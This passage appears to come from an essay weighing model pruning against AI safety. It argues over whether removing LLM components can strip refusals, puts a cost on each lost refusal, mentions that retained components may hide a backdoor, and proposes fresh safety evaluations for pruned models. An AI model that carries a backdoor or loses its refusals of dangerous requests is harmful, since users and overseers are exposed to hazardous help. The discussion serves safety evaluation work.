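The cautious position is to keep every component that nobody has proved irrelevant. The main argument for it is that deleting a necessary component can remove a safeguard, which is worse than wasting computation on a useless one. Pruning sometimes doesn't even save disk space. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) measured 39 pruned configurations in which scattered weights had been set to zero, and none took up less space, because the files still stored every zero.

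However, the rule forbids nearly all pruning when applied strictly to a large language model, since almost no component has a certificate. This gives up the memory and computation savings from removing entire layers, which determine whether a model can run on a phone. It also leaves auditors a larger model to explain. NASA points out that projects usually don't verify software they don't need, which creates risks, and components that everyone ignores create similar risks. A component kept as a precaution can also be part of a backdoor or another hazard.

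Suppose pruning saves $3,000 a day in the example above. If the true rate of lost refusals were at the upper bound of 300 a day, the company would save $10 for each additional harmful answer. It might accept that if the answers were mildly offensive jokes, but it would be absurd to accept it for help with a biological weapon. In that case the cautious position seems clearly right, at least until someone has a much better argument for pruning than an unchanged test score.

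Developers of less dangerous systems can instead treat the pruned model as a new model and run every safety evaluation that a new model would face. They then don't have to claim that the deleted parts were irrelevant, which they need to do only if they want the pruned model to inherit the original's safety evidence. This approach proves nothing about the deleted components, and the pruned model can't rely on the original's record in use. But it holds the pruned model to the same standard as any other model of its size, and most developers can't currently show more than that for the original.
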